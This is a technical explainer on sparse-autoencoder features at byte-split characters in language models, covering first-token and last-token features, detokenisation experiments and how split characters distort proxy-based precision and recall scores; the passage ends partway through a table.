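Chinese is less regular, because many common characters have their own tokens while others are split. A complete character is readable and the last token of a split one is only a fragment, but a new complete character or the first token of a split one can follow either. Bricken and colleagues found one feature that fires on both complete characters and last tokens, and another that fires only on first tokens and predicts last tokens. This is good evidence for their account, because a feature that merely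 recognised a kind of token would not be expected to fire on both complete characters and last tokens.

A character split into two tokens has only a first and a last token, but one left as three single bytes, like ꙮ in Gemma 3, also has a middle token. Two more bytes must follow the first, and one more must follow the second. It is not known whether models use separate features for these two positions.

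### Could the first-token feature just reflect a common token?

A/1/3399 might instead exist simply because D8 is common. First tokens are very common because many characters share them. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) observes that the bytes E4 to ED are far more frequent than other bytes in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. An SAE is trained to keep its average error low, and reserving a feature for a common token reduces that error a lot.

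SAEs do behave like this. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Newer models show similar dependence on particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as candidates for reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens.

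As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of model A, which keeps the same numbers but destroys what the model has learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". A feature for D8 could therefore appear in a network that has learned nothing about Arabic, so A/1/3399 firing on first tokens is weak evidence that the model uses it to complete letters.

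The shuffled-model control is less of a problem for A/1/3450, which fires on many different tokens. Some of the shuffled model's features also fired on several tokens, but Bricken and colleagues couldn't find sensible interpretations for them.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for larger models. It compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on randomised versions of those models. Automatically written descriptions of the features often scored about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. The randomised models' features tended to depend on one or a few tokens at every depth, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later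 layers.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the two kinds of SAE directly for Pythia-70m and found very little similarity, and that little was consistent with simple single-token features. A randomised control therefore matters most for first-token features.

Dooms and Wilhelm's own remedy suggests a direct test. They add a table with one learned vector per token to the SAE's output:

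$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d + W_{\text{lookup}}(t) ,$$

where t is the current token. The table supplies whatever all occurrences of D8 have in common, so the features only have to account for the differences between them. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the share of features that respond to any single token in isolation to below 5%. If A/1/3399 only reflects the identity of the token D8, an SAE of this kind should have no counterpart to it. A feature that also depends on the preceding letters should survive.

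### Evidence from logit weights and ablation

Logit weights are stronger evidence than firing patterns because they depend on the model's later matrices, which aren't used to train the SAE. In a shuffled model, we would have no reason to expect a feature that fires on D7 to promote the bytes that complete Hebrew letters. If A/1/1016 promotes them, the trained model must have learned that connection.

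Frequency may still play a role. The SAE may have learned a separate feature for D7 because the token is common, even if the model uses the feature's direction to predict the next byte.

Ablation tests how removing a feature changes the model's predictions on actual text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the prediction of "s" more than that of any other token, so the feature helps the model write "it's" and "John's". The firing pattern alone would suggest only that it detects apostrophes. Knowing its effect also helps explain why it doesn't fire on some of them.

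Bricken and colleagues use the feature A/1/3450 as their detailed ablation example. Setting it to zero in a short Arabic text made every token in Arabic script less likely and a full stop more likely. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the list "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and report that text generated this way matches their interpretation of the feature.

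These results show that A/1/3450 makes the model produce Arabic script, but they are weaker evidence about split characters. The feature was active on every token of the short example, and it typically skips first tokens, so the example probably contained no split characters. A better test would set A/1/3399 to zero on D8 and measure whether AB becomes less likely. The online browser includes ablations for every feature, so anyone can look for such cases.

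*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger ablation study, which analysed 3.9 million features in six models. It removed single-token features and measured the logit of the token on which each feature fires. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, that logit fell significantly more than it did after removing comparable other features. This does not test the prediction account, because for a feature on D8 the method would measure the logit of D8 itself, while the account concerns the bytes that follow.

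The study's counts of single-token features also leave out word fragments, because they include only tokens that start with a space or an equivalent marker. In GPT-2 small, this rule cut the number of candidates from 4,227 to 364. It would also exclude a bare D8. The study does show that single-token features can affect a model's output.

Bricken and colleagues also raise an objection about single-token features in general. A model can learn which tokens tend to follow D8 from simple statistics on pairs of tokens, without using its MLP, so it is unclear why it would have an MLP feature for D8. Their answer depends on the size of the SAE.

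### How dictionary size changes the features

The SAE's list of feature directions is often called its dictionary. With a larger dictionary, several narrower features tend to replace one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, which is unrelated to splitting characters into tokens. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 printable characters. The SAE has one base64 feature when its dictionary has 512 features, three when it has 4,096, and many more when it has 16,384.

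Of the three features, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weight to further digits. This is because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is a sign that the next token isn't a digit. As with ث, the tokeniser limits what can come next, and a separate feature covers the position where the limit applies. Finding the same pattern in plain unaccented characters makes the account of split characters more believable.

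Feature splitting also answers the objection about pairs. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on the token "P" at the start of a word. In a larger one, they found many features for "P" in different contexts, each with different effects on the output. Token pairs can't capture those differences, so the small dictionary's feature was probably a blend of features that do need the MLP. The same could be true of D8, since the most likely completion depends on the preceding letters and on whether the language is Arabic or Farsi, but they didn't show this for D8.

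The GPT-2 results from Dooms and Wilhelm seem to show the opposite, because the features responded to fewer tokens as the dictionary grew. But Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model each token with no preceding text, so their results can't show whether different features respond to the same token in different contexts.

The two-feature cycles for Tamil and Chinese come from A/0, the smallest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues expect them to become more complex in larger dictionaries, and Arabic already has at least four features in A/1, so the number of features per script isn't fixed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measured averages of about 1.5 to 3 features per concept in more recent SAEs and uses 2.5 as a working value. Each of a concept's features then fires on only about 40% of the relevant samples. If a last-token feature split in this way, an analyst looking at one of the resulting features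 would not see it fire on most last tokens or on any first tokens.

Features can also differ between training runs by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. SAEs of the type that Bricken and colleagues used were more stable. The two main features here also reappeared in model B, with activation correlations of 0.91 for Arabic and 0.92 for Hebrew. The case studies report no such match for A/1/3399 or A/1/1016.

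### How reliably models complete characters

The prediction account depends on models learning which bytes can follow a first token. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model learns this. They trained a 355-million-parameter model on 80 billion tokens of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its byte-fallback tokeniser has only 8,000 entries, so it splits many characters into single bytes. At 420 points in training, they gave the model the beginning of a character and checked whether its continuation was valid UTF-8.

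Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, and validity after 4.2 billion. When a sentence preceded the character, validity levelled off first.

The final scores depend heavily on how one counts. The main measure gives partial credit for unfinished characters:

$$V_{\text{partial}} = \frac{b_c + p\,b_i}{|B|} ,$$

where b_c is the number of bytes in complete characters, b_i the number in the last, possibly unfinished one, p the fraction of that character produced so far, and |B| the total number of bytes. The strict measure requires the whole output to be valid, so it also fails an output that merely stops partway through a character.

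| Characters | Partial credit | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 96.21% | 50.47% |
| Uncommon | 95.57% | 32.48% |
| Rare | 95.26% | 30.24% |
| Never seen in training | 86.97% | 33.33% |

A model can complete a character validly but still produce the wrong one. The model produced the intended character 60.30% of the time when given a sentence and the first part of the character. Moon and colleagues examined 51 failures in which the model had rated the correct completion as more likely than its own output. In all of them, the wrong byte was a continuation byte, and always the same one for a given lead byte, such as 80 after E3 or 97 after EC. The model had learned that a continuation byte must follow but wasn't using the context to choose the right one.

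The experiment shows that a model can learn the general rule without reliably picking the right character. A first-token feature might help with either task. Moon and colleagues didn't look at features, so their results support the assumption behind the prediction account but don't test the account.

Moon and colleagues also tested ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Strict validity ranged from 0.9% for Gemma 3 1B to 89.8% for Qwen3.5 9B, but the Qwen model produced the intended character in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for Llama 2 7B. They suggest that models with small vocabularies do better because they are trained more on single bytes.

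### Evidence from larger models

A brief search found no replication of the first-token and last-token pairs in a larger model. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments appear with the paper, reproduced its core results, but in another one-layer model, and the features he highlights in his summary are for title case and the phrase "and I". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) successfully applied the SAE method to a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

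The closest match is in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features. Feature 9528 in one SAE for GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, promotes these ten tokens most strongly:

| Type of token | Tokens and logit weights |
|---|---|
| First byte alone | D9 (1.63), D8 (1.50) |
| Whole letter | ن (1.58), ه (1.57), ا (1.54), د (1.54), م (1.48), ر (1.44), ت (1.44) |
| Whole letter and first byte of the next | ا + D8 (1.50) |

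The page displays D9 and D8 as Ù and Ø, the symbols GPT-2's tokeniser uses for those bytes. All ten tokens can follow a complete Arabic letter, and none can complete an unfinished one. This is the same pattern as for A/1/3450, in a deeper model with a different tokeniser. But the page shows no text on which the feature fires, so we don't know whether it fires on first tokens.

Neuronpedia also lists a feature for Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "various forms of the Arabic script". The label doesn't show which token of a split letter activates the feature. To find out, someone would have to run the model on Arabic text with split letters and record the feature's activation at each token.

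## Why information about a character gathers on its last token

The prediction account explains last-token firing by what can come after each half of a character. Another reason is that these models read text in the order the computer stores it, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones.

Suppose two Arabic texts are identical until one continues with ث (D8 AB) and the other with ت (D8 AA, pronounced "t"). At D8, the model has received exactly the same tokens in both texts, so its activations are the same, and so is the value of every feature:

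$$f_i(\mathbf{x}^j) = F_i(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_j)$$

The model and the SAE compute a feature's activation at each token from only that token and the ones before it. If two texts are identical until one has ث (D8 AB) and the other has ت (D8 AA), no feature can be on at D8 in one text and off in the other. The texts first differ at AB and AA, so that is the earliest point where a feature can respond to ث without also responding to ت.

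The general argument has three steps:

1. A feature's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.
2. Many characters share the same first token. D8, for example, opens 64 code points.
3. The character's identity is therefore still open at the first token, and only the last token settles it.

A feature can still fire early if the context makes the character likely. After ثلا, ث is a likely next letter because it leads to ثلاثة ("three"), and a feature could respond to that on D8 or even sooner. But it would be just as active in a text that starts the same way and continues with a different letter, so it would represent only a prediction of ث.

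The table shows how many code points are still possible after each token, which depends on where the tokeniser splits the character. The example of the Ukrainian letter ґ comes from *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, which reports that the GPT-OSS tokeniser splits it into two single bytes.

| Character and cuts | After the first token | After the second | After the third |
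|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic ث: D8 / AB | 64, all Arabic | 1 | |
| Ukrainian ґ: D2 / 91 | 64, all Cyrillic | 1 | |
| Devanagari अ: E0 A4 / 85 | 64, all Devanagari | 1 | |
| Chinese 茎 ("stem"): E8 8C / 8E | 64, all Chinese | 1 | |
| Cyrillic ꙮ: EA / 99 / AE | 4,096, from several scripts | 64, all Cyrillic | 1 |

### Script features need a different explanation

In the first four rows, the first token is enough to identify the script. A/1/3450, the Arabic script feature from the one-layer model, could therefore fire on D8 just as accurately, but it typically doesn't. The left-to-right argument explains why a feature for the letter ث can't fire reliably before AB, but not why a feature for Arabic script would also fire that late.

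The Arabic feature fires on AB even though D8 is better evidence of Arabic. D8 can only begin an Arabic character, while AB by itself could belong to several scripts. The alternation of next-token predictions must therefore explain the pattern, because a feature that promotes the start of another Arabic character is useful after AB and harmful after D8.

That explanation is strongest for features close to the output. In a model with more than one layer, later layers can combine "this is Arabic" with "this character is unfinished", so an early feature for Arabic script could fire on both halves of ث without making the prediction worse. Whether early features actually fire on both halves is an open question.

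When a tokenizer splits a character into single bytes, the model sometimes can't identify the script until after the first byte. For example, Moon and colleagues note that Korean syllables start with the bytes EA to ED, and EA also starts the Cyrillic ꙮ. The preceding text usually identifies the script, so the ambiguity matters mainly at the start of a text or where the script changes.

### How models put words back together

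A model that processes text left to right can first combine information from all of a character's tokens at the last one, but that doesn't mean it does so there. The best evidence on whether it does comes from words, which tokenisers split far more often than they split letters. In a process researchers call detokenisation, a model's early layers combine several tokens into a representation of one larger unit.

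Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, ran 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each through Meta's Llama 2 7B, along with nonwords made by shuffling the real words' tokens while keeping typical endings at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords based on the model's vector at a single token. The classifier was right up to 89% of the time at the last token, but only 61% of the time at the second-to-last token in words of three or more tokens, where guessing would give 50%. The earlier tokens of a word also occur together often, so familiarity with the sequence doesn't explain the difference.

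They also tested whether the last token's vector encodes which word it belongs to. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", split them into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and found the vocabulary entry most similar to the last piece's vector. By layer 15, this entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases. Words that the tokeniser itself splits have no vocabulary entry, so for those they inserted the last token's vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word correctly 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, the model failed with every layer's vector.

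The MLPs were essential for recovering whole words. In about 5% of layers, the MLP's output at the last token resembled the whole word. Removing just those outputs reduced the share of recovered words from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps in more detail using the same model. They too split words that have their own token, then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word, both taken from the second-to-last layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This similarity predicts the model's behaviour fairly well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24%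 for the lowest fifth.

They then paired splits that worked with splits that failed. "po·or" gives a vector close to "poor" (0.91), while "err·or" gives a poor match for "error" (0.48). The two splits share their last token, so any difference has to come from the first. In other pairs, such as "fo·lder" and "fo·od", the first token is the same and the last one differs. For each pair, they copied the output of one component, at the last token, from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far this moved the final vector towards the successful word, where 100% would be a complete recovery:

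| Pair | Shared token | Copying layer 1 attention | Best result from copying one MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| po·or, err·or | Last | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| fo·lder, fo·od | First | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. When the first tokens differ, copying the attention output has the largest effect, because attention brings information about the first token to the last one. When the first tokens are the same, attention delivers nearly the same signal in both runs, so copying its output changes almost nothing. The difference between the runs then comes from the MLP, which combines that signal with the last token.

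Attention also carries information between neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter ran a control with ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying layer 1 attention had about an eighth of the effect it had for split words (6.2% compared with 50.8%).

A simpler intervention provides the most direct evidence that information about a character gathers on its last token. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the second of two tokens lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. Changing that output at the first token had virtually no effect.

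When a word is split into three to six tokens, the middle tokens relay information about the first token to the last. Each does this over two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the middle token before it. Replacing the vectors at all the middle tokens with those from a failed split lowered the similarity at the last token by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. If characters work the same way, the middle byte of ꙮ, 99, would pass information about the first byte, EA, to the last byte, AE.

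### In which layers this happens

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. For some of these models, the table shows the layer by which the vector at the last token accounts for 80% of the recovery.

| Model | Layers | How it represents position | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | Rotary | 1 | 2 |
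| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Rotary | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Rotary | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 3 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | Distance penalty (ALiBi) | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 5 | 8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 13 |

Rotary encoding gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. A model with learned encoding stores one vector for each absolute position and has to infer the distance from those. Busigin and Pinter suspect this is why these models take longer, but haven't tested it. The tokeniser doesn't seem to explain the difference, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same one and still differ.

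Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the first step without running a model on any text. Each attention layer has several heads, which choose separately which earlier tokens to draw on. In GPT-2's first layer, they split each head's score for an earlier token into six terms, some depending on the tokens and some on their positions. The term for the two tokens alone is

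$$T_{i,j,h} = \frac{\mathbf{e}_i\,W_h^{QK}\,\mathbf{e}_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where e_i and e_j are the vectors of the current and the earlier token before any layer has processed them, W_h^QK contains the weights of head h, and σ_i and σ_j come from normalisation. A high value means that the head tends to attend from token i back to token j.

For the token "iens", two heads gave their highest value to " sap", the token that completes "sapiens". The best head ranked tokens that belong together above other tokens 88% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The positional terms favour nearby tokens, so the first layer tends to attend to tokens that are both close and related.

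GPT-2 may still need later layers to finish combining a character's tokens. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, GPT-2 Large didn't reach 80% until layer 7 of 36. The weights show which tokens a head prefers, but not how much information the last token has received. They are still the closest evidence for the one-layer model, which must combine the two halves of ث in its only layer.

### From words to characters

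Busigin and Pinter tested only English words, but Kaplan and colleagues ran one experiment on Arabic. They added Arabic words to Llama 2's vocabulary, making each new entry from the vector of the word's last token. They used a little training to adjust the entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. When one of these words came next, the model predicted its new token 40.2% of the time, almost as often as the original model predicted the word's first token (41.3%). When the entries were made by averaging the vectors of each word's tokens, the figure was only 11.7%. The last token's vector can therefore represent an Arabic word well, but the experiment doesn't distinguish words whose letters are split across tokens from words split only between letters.

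Extending the results to split characters is therefore an inference. A direct test would be fairly easy, because a byte-level vocabulary has a token for every byte. An experimenter could take characters that have their own token, split them by hand and use the intact characters as the reference. Suitable pairs include ث (D8 AB) and Ы (D0 AB), which share their last byte, like "po·or" and "err·or", and ث and ت (D8 AA), which share their first, like "fo·lder" and "fo·od". An experimenter could also use Kamoda and colleagues' calculation to check whether any head in GPT-2 attends from AB back to D8. Nobody appears to have published either test.

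Split characters may be easier for the model to put together than split words. When the model fails to combine the pieces of a word, it often treats the last piece as the start of a new word. After "advance·d", for example, it predicts endings that would make "draft" or "diet". AB can't be the start of a new character, because no character starts with a continuation byte. And since AB means little by itself, the model needs information about the earlier token to interpret it.

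But a letter is only part of a word, and the word may be more useful to the model. The GPT-OSS tokeniser splits the Ukrainian обґрунтування ("substantiation") into six tokens: об, D2, 91, рун, ту and вання. The byte 91 is the last token of ґ but only the third token of the word. If the model assembles the word on the sixth token, 91 may do little more than pass information to later tokens, and a feature for ґ may be weak or absent there. Chinese is a closer parallel to the English experiments, because a single character is often a word or a meaningful part of one.

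### When the first token already carries meaning

The first token of a Chinese character can also carry information about its meaning, because characters that share a first token often share a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. For example, the characters for "suffer" and "dig" both contain the "hand" radical. The match is imperfect because characters that share a first token come from a block of 64 code points, which can begin or end partway through the characters with one radical.

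Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used these mismatches to test whether models rely on first tokens. For example, 骆 ("camel", E9 AA 86) and 骶 ("tailbone", E9 AA B6) share a first token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, but 骆 has the "horse" radical and 骶 has the "bone" radical. 驸 ("extra horse", E9 A9 B8) has the same radical as 骆 but a different first token. Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether pairs like these contain the same radical, and separately asked them to rate the characters' similarity in meaning from 1 to 5. The effects below take into account an independent measure of that similarity.

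| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 5,144 | 520 | 816 |
| Characters with the same first token that share a radical | 70% | 94% | 92% |
| Effect of a shared first token on answering "yes" (percentage points) | +22 | +54 | +43 |
| Effect of a shared radical on answering "yes" (percentage points) | +57 | +37 | +19 |
| Effect of a shared first token on the similarity rating | +0.59 | +0.26 | +0.74 |

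GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were more likely to answer "yes" for pairs like "camel" and "tailbone", which share only a token, than for pairs that share only the radical. Their larger vocabularies leave only rarer characters split, so their questions were harder than GPT-4's, and the result doesn't mean they are more easily misled by shared tokens. In the rating task, which never mentioned radicals, the models still rated characters as more alike when they shared a first token. Sharing a first token also made a character less likely to be picked as the odd one out of five.

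In another test, Haslett compared one-token characters with characters split into three single-byte tokens. GPT-4 gave the correct "yes" a probability of 0.986 for three-byte pairs with the same radical, but only 0.219 for one-token pairs, even though one-token characters are more common. Nearly all the three-byte pairs with the same radical also start with the same byte, so GPT-4 may simply have matched that byte, as Haslett acknowledges.

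So a feature for plants or hand movements could become active on a character's first token, before the model has processed the whole character. The left-to-right argument rules this out only for features that distinguish between characters with the same first token. But Haslett measured answers rather than activations, so the results don't show that any such feature fires on the first token.

They are equally consistent with information gathering on the last token. In Llama 2, the last token received almost the same attention signal in English splits that shared a first token, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the same happens in Chinese, the last tokens of "camel" and "tailbone" receive a common signal from E9 AA, which would make their vectors more alike than the characters' meanings warrant.

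### When the tokens are an unfamiliar pair

Detokenisation also depends on whether the model has seen the combination, or something close to it, before. Jang and colleagues suspected that partial tokens depend heavily on neighbouring tokens, and tested this with pairs that form valid text but almost never occur together, such as the two tokens of ट能. Models were highly prone to errors on phrases containing these pairs. Llama 3.1 made 90% fewer errors when the same phrases were split into different tokens, so most of the errors came from the tokenisation rather than the odd wording.

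This evidence is behavioural and the pairs are deliberately extreme, but it suggests that the model may never properly combine the information about a rare split character on its last token. The English results also support this, since Kaplan and colleagues recovered only about 40% of words when a typo had changed the tokens. If a character's feature stays off at the last token of a rare character, the model may have failed to identify the character, and the feature may be working normally.

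### Where to expect a feature to fire

The layer also matters. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million SAE features in five models and found that single-token features are concentrated in layer 0. An SAE on layer 0 may therefore contain a feature for the byte AB in any script, while a feature for ث should appear only after attention has added information about the preceding byte, D8.

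| The feature responds to | Where to expect it |
|---|---|
| One particular split character | Its last token, after the first few layers |
| A word with split characters | The last token of the word |
| A script, near the output | Last tokens, often with another feature on first tokens |
| A script, in earlier layers of a deep model | Possibly every token, but untested |
| Characters that share a first token, such as many with one radical | Possibly the first token onwards |
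| One particular byte | Wherever the byte occurs, mostly in the earliest layers |

Only the third row is based on direct observation of features at split characters, and that observation comes from a one-layer model. The first two rows are based on the experiments on words and the left-to-right argument, which holds for any model that processes text in one direction.

A token that crosses a character boundary can be the last token of one character and the first token of the next. For example, the token E0 A5 8D E0 A4 completes the Devanagari sign ् and begins the letter न. A feature for ् can fire on this token, but a feature for न can't fire until the next byte, A8.

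## How splitting distorts token-by-token scores

To check whether a feature detects Arabic script, an analyst has to label every token as Arabic or not and compare the labels with the feature's activations. A token such as AB is hard to label because it isn't a character of any script by itself. Bricken and colleagues handled this with a proxy, a score computed from the text alone that estimates whether a token belongs to the context the feature is thought to detect. Their proxy counts both halves of a split Arabic letter as Arabic. The feature they compared with it typically fires on only one half, so it scores lower in the comparison even if it responds to every letter.

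### How the Arabic proxy works

For a string of tokens s, the proxy is a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of s in Arabic script, and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. A score above zero means s is more typical of Arabic script than of text in general. Bricken and colleagues use logarithms because they expected a feature's activations to follow log-likelihoods, since the feature adds to the logits.

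The denominator is easy to estimate. They multiply the frequencies of the individual tokens and ignore their order:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

The numerator is harder, because estimating it directly would take a separate model of Arabic text. Bayes' rule avoids this by turning the question round, from how likely the string is in Arabic to how likely the string is to be Arabic:

$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

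Putting this into the ratio cancels P(s), which leaves

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})} .$$

The score of a script proxy therefore depends only on how likely s is to be Arabic and how common Arabic is in the data, not on the token frequencies.

To estimate P(Arabic | s), they look at which Unicode blocks the characters come from:

- If every character is in a block for Arabic script, such as U+0600 to U+06FF or U+0750 to U+077F, the probability is 1.
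- If any character comes from elsewhere, the probability is 10⁻¹⁰. A value of zero would make the logarithm undefined. Spaces and shared punctuation marks count as non-Arabic.
- If s is a single token that isn't a complete character, they sample random occurrences of that token and use the share that belong to Arabic script.

They estimate P(Arabic) by applying the same rules to a random sample of the data. Since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, 0.0013 is a reasonable value for illustration. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

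| String | P(Arabic \| s) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic characters only | 1 | 6.6 |
| Partial token that is Arabic 1% of the time | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Partial token that is Arabic 0.13% of the time | 0.0013 | 0 |
| Any string with a non-Arabic character | 10⁻¹⁰ | −16.4 |

A partial token that belongs to Arabic script only 1% of the time still gets a clearly positive score, because 1% is nearly eight times Arabic's share of the data.

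So far, these are scores for strings, while the feature has an activation at each token. To score token j, the proxy takes the highest score of any string that ends there:

$$\text{score}(t_j) = \max_{i \le j}\; \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid t_i \ldots t_j)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Bricken and colleagues explain that earlier tokens can affect a feature's activation, so the Arabic feature, for example, might fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic string. Their base64 proxy can also rise with length. It gives each permitted character a probability of 1/64 and compares the product with the token frequencies, so a longer string can provide more evidence. The Arabic proxy is capped because P(Arabic | s) is never more than 1, so a string of fifty Arabic letters scores 6.6, the same as a single letter. However, taking the maximum does change the scores of split characters.

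### The proxy's scores for the two halves of ث

At D8, the shortest string is the token D8 alone. It isn't a complete character, so the sampling rule applies. Since D8 can only begin an Arabic character, its share should be close to 100% and its score close to 6.6. Longer strings can't score higher than that.

At AB, the proxy has several strings to choose from. Suppose that 1% of the occurrences of AB are in Arabic, and that the letter follows a space:

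| String ending at AB | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Partial token, Arabic 1% of the time | 2.0 |
| D8 AB | Complete Arabic letter | 6.6 |
| Space, D8, AB | Contains a space | −16.4 |

The highest value is 6.6, so both halves of the letter get the top score. The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, typically fires only on AB. A token-by-token comparison therefore counts D8 as a miss, although a companion feature covers D8.

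The proxy is right about D8, which is excellent evidence of Arabic. But a feature that promotes the start of the next letter should be off there, because the second half of the current letter comes next. Ranking features by how well they match the proxy would put a feature that fires on both halves of a letter above one that fires once per letter.

The sampling rule can also go wrong in text that isn't Arabic. Suppose the tokeniser splits the Cyrillic letter Ы into the tokens D0 and AB. The string D0 AB scores −16.4, but AB by itself scores 2.0, and the proxy keeps the higher score, so it marks the second half of a Russian letter as Arabic. Applied literally, the rule gives a positive score to every occurrence of any partial token that is Arabic more than 0.13% of the time. A good Arabic feature stays off in Russian text, so each of these tokens there would count as another miss.

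Tokens that cross a character boundary, such as GPT-4's 20 D8, cause the opposite error. If ث starts a word, that token contains the space and D8, so every longer string that ends at AB includes the space, and the proxy has to use the score of AB alone. If AB were Arabic less than 0.13% of the time, its score would be negative, and a feature that correctly fired there would seem to fire on non-Arabic text. Whether this affected the one-layer model depends on which crossing tokens its vocabulary contains.

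### Precision, recall and correlation

Once the proxy has labelled the tokens, the analyst can count how often the feature agrees with it. Precision is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires that the proxy marks as Arabic. Recall is the share of the tokens marked as Arabic on which the feature fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{feature fires and proxy marks}}{\text{feature fires}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{feature fires and proxy marks}}{\text{proxy marks}}$$

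Bricken and colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity, but in statistics specificity usually means the share of non-Arabic tokens on which the feature does not fire. That measure would be nearly useless for a rare script, because a feature that fired at random on one token in a thousand would have a specificity of 99.9%.

Precision also depends on what counts as firing. The precision of A/1/3450 is 81% when any activation above zero counts, but 25% among tokens where the feature is barely active.

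Precision and recall are still in use. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs, counts a feature as firing whenever its activation is above zero and reports precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The benchmark uses synthetic data, so the features present in each sample are known. For real text, scoring relies on the proxy instead, so any errors in the proxy affect the feature's score.

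The Pearson correlation is a single number that reflects both kinds of error and can also take the strength of the activations into account. It is 1 if the two quantities rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For two yes-or-no variables, F for "the feature fires" and S for "the proxy marks the token", it is

$$\rho = \frac{P(F \text{ and } S) - P(F)\,P(S)}{\sqrt{P(F)\,(1-P(F))\;P(S)\,(1-P(S))}} .$$

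The numerator is how much more often the two coincide than they would by chance.

### A perfect feature with an imperfect score

An invented example shows how much splitting alone can change these numbers. Suppose a text has 100 Arabic characters. The tokeniser splits 40 of them into two tokens each and keeps the other 60 as single tokens, which makes 140 tokens. The feature is perfect in the sense that it fires on the last token of every character and nowhere else, so it fires 100 times.

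If the proxy marks every token of the script, as the one above is meant to do, it marks all 140 tokens, and the feature misses the 40 first tokens. Precision is 1, but recall is 100/140, or 0.71.

A cruder proxy might decode each token separately and check whether the result is an Arabic character. This proxy marks only the 60 whole characters, because partial tokens such as D8 and AB don't decode to anything on their own. The feature fires on all 60, so recall is now 1, but it also fires on the last tokens of 40 split characters, which the proxy doesn't mark, so precision is 0.60.

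| | Proxy marks every token of the script | Proxy rejects partial tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens marked | 140 | 60 |
| Feature fires on marked tokens | 100 | 60 |
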